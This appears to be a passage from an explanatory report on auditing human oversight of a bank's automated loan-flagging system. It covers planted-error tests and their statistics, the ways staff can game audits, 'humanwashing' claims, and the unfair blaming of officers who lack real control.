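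*Understanding* is harder to score. The auditor can ask the officer what the flag predicts, for whom it is often wrong, and what evidence would have changed the officer's mind. For a more demanding test, the auditor can give the officer 20 old flagged files whose outcomes the bank knows but the officer doesn't, and ask which flags the officer would check first. An officer who can recite the training material but chooses files at random hasn't learned how to use it. The files have to come from flagged applicants who got a loan anyway, so they may not be typical of all flagged files.

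For *time and reasons*, the bank logs how long each file took and which documents the officer opened, and asks for a one-line reason for overrides and for a random sample of agreements. Suppose the officer typically spent 70 seconds on a file and opened the payslip in one file out of five. The bank learns more by comparing the log with the reasons than from either alone, because a reason that cites the payslip is false if the officer never opened it. However, officers who feel watched may keep documents open for show or avoid overrides they would have to defend. The bank can reduce this risk by telling staff what it records and keeping the log out of pay reviews.

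The auditor can also compute the *responsibility share*. It is 0.42 for this officer, who granted 20 of the 200 flagged applications and refused 40 of the other 800. The officer is therefore not simply copying the flag, but could be choosing at random when to depart from it. To rule that out, the bank needs files on which it knows the flag is wrong.

### Forty planted errors

The EDPS describes a precedent from security screening called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one.

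The bank could similarly invent 40 applicants whose payslips show a much higher income than the screen does. The system flags them because of the false figure on the screen, and an officer who opens the payslip can see that the flag is wrong. No real applicant loses a loan, but the bank must exclude these files from the responsibility share and from the data it uses to retrain the model.

Suppose the officer overturns 6 of the 40 wrong flags (15%) and 20 of the 200 ordinary flags (10%). These results don't establish that the officer is more likely to overturn wrong flags. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 7% to 29%, which includes 10%. An officer who overturned one flag in ten at random would overturn six or more of the 40 wrong flags about one time in five.

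If the officer kept overturning exactly 15%, the interval would just exclude 10% after about 140 planted errors. But that calculation treats the 10% as exact and ignores chance variation in the officer's results. If the true rates are 15% and 10%, the bank needs about 400 planted errors and 2,000 ordinary flags, or ten batches as large as this one, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much better officer would be easier to recognise. If the officer had overturned 16 of the 40 planted errors, the interval would have run from 26% to 55%, and the bank could have stopped after this batch.

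The ordinary flags are also an imperfect comparison, because some of them are wrong. If the officer recognises those, the 10% includes some good overrides, and the gap between the two figures understates the officer's skill. The bank could get a cleaner comparison by adding files with flags it has confirmed are right.

The upper end of the interval is 29%, so even this small test is enough to conclude that the officer probably misses at least seven in ten errors of this kind. If the bank had set a pass mark of 50%, the officer would have failed. Nine more batches would only show whether the officer does slightly better than chance, so the bank would do better to find out why the officer misses so many errors.

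If the log shows that the officer left the payslip closed in most of the planted files, the likely causes are the pace of work and the layout of the screen. If the officer opened it and agreed with the flag anyway, the auditor should ask about training and about what happens to people who override flags. The bank can then make one change, such as showing the payslip next to the income figure, and repeat the test with new files.

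The bank could also add a second officer, known as the four-eyes principle. The AI Act requires two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. The EDPS notes that two people who judge separately are not swayed by each other's opinions. If each officer independently caught 15% of the errors and either could overturn a flag, together they would catch 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%. They would also overturn 19% of the ordinary flags instead of 10%, and the bank would pay for another 25 hours per 1,000 files. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two officers working from the same screen at the same pace tend to miss the same errors.

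### How an audit can mislead

A quota for overrides would make the planted-error test useless. An officer could meet a 15% quota by overturning flags at random, without reading any files. On average, they would overturn 6 of the 40 planted errors, and the total wouldn't show that they had guessed.

Officers may also recognise the test. If 40 of the 240 flags are planted, that is one in six, and officers will soon tell each other what to look for. Even if they don't recognise individual files, so many obvious errors may make them more alert than they are in an ordinary week. Planting fewer errors makes the test more realistic, but collecting enough of them then takes longer.

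Afterwards, the auditor can ask officers to guess which files were planted. If they do much better than chance, the catch rate overstates how often they catch real errors. Time spent on a file is a less reliable sign that an officer recognized a plant, because a careful officer would also spend longer on a payslip that contradicts the screen.

If the catch rate becomes a target, officers will learn to pass the test. They might compare every income with the payslip and catch 90% of the planted errors, but never notice an outdated employment contract. To prevent this, the bank can vary the errors and keep some types secret. But it then has to keep inventing new ones, and it can't easily compare one year's results with the next. Immediate feedback, as in X-ray screening, creates a similar conflict because it helps officers learn but also shows them what the test files look like.

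Averages can hide a group for whom the oversight fails completely. Suppose ten of the 40 invented applicants are self-employed and the officer catches none of the errors in their files. The confidence interval for that catch rate still reaches 28%, so the officer may be no worse with the self-employed than with anyone else. The EDPS recommends samples that cover different groups, with more reviews where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. That is good advice, but drawing conclusions about each group requires many more files.

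Auditors also have interests of their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into oversight, for example by limiting auditors' terms, having several people decide together and letting courts review the result. The idea comes from democratic theory, and Laux doesn't claim that it guarantees safe systems. The EDPS adds that it may fail if everyone involved shares an organisation's biased norms.

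### Humanwashing

Suppose the bank tells applicants that "a human makes every decision", although it knows from the audit how little the officer catches. This is *humanwashing*, the counterpart of greenwashing.

Wilson and colleagues blame part of the problem on the word "loop". Engineers once drew loops in which a machine's sensors sent signals to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine. A person who supervised a remote robot was part of that circuit. A lending decision usually has no such return path, since the process ends when the letter goes to the applicant. In everyday speech, people who are "in the loop" are merely kept informed, so the phrase can suggest control when the person only receives information.

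Data protection law gives organisations one reason to exaggerate the human role. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Liability Directive, proposed but later withdrawn, would have added another by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

The obvious remedy is for the bank to publish what its officer changes, for example that the officer overturned 10% of ordinary flags and caught 6 of 40 planted errors. Laux proposes a similar duty to publish test results and to disclose whether oversight is genuine or symbolic. Applicants could use the figures in complaints, and fraudsters might conclude that the officer doesn't read payslips. The bank can limit the risk of fraud by publishing the rates but not the types of error. It may also have to admit that many of its decisions legally count as automated, and give applicants the safeguards the law then requires.

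### Blame without control

A human operator who makes a system look safe is also convenient to blame when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such operators.

The EDPS compares this to the verdict of "pilot error" in aviation, which can obscure poor training, confusing instruments or pressure from the airline. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why there were so many alerts and why the procedures didn't help.

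Suppose an applicant loses a house because someone mistyped their income, and the bank disciplines the officer who signed the refusal. The officer had 90 seconds to decide, and the payslip was on the fourth screen. By the standard of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the officer had more responsibility than ability to prevent the error, and the bank should have asked who set the time limit and designed the screen.

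The bank has several ways to correct the mismatch, and each has a cost:

- *Give the officer more control.* Allowing six minutes per file instead of 90 seconds would take 100 hours per 1,000 applications instead of 25.
- *Move responsibility to those who have control.* A named manager could sign for the pace and the screen, and the officer would answer only for what they could reasonably have noticed. Managers may resist this, and people will argue about what was reasonable.
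- *Investigate causes before assigning blame.* Officers would report mistakes more openly, but a careless one might escape the consequences.
- *Stop presenting the officer as a safeguard.* The bank could automate the decisions openly and have a person hear appeals. Applicants who don't appeal would then get no individual attention.

The EDPS also warns against using human oversight to excuse a defective system. In this case, the best remedy may be a program that compares the income on the screen with the payslip before the system calculates a score. It could catch most of the 40 planted errors in seconds, and the officer could use the time saved to look for facts that no program is designed to check.
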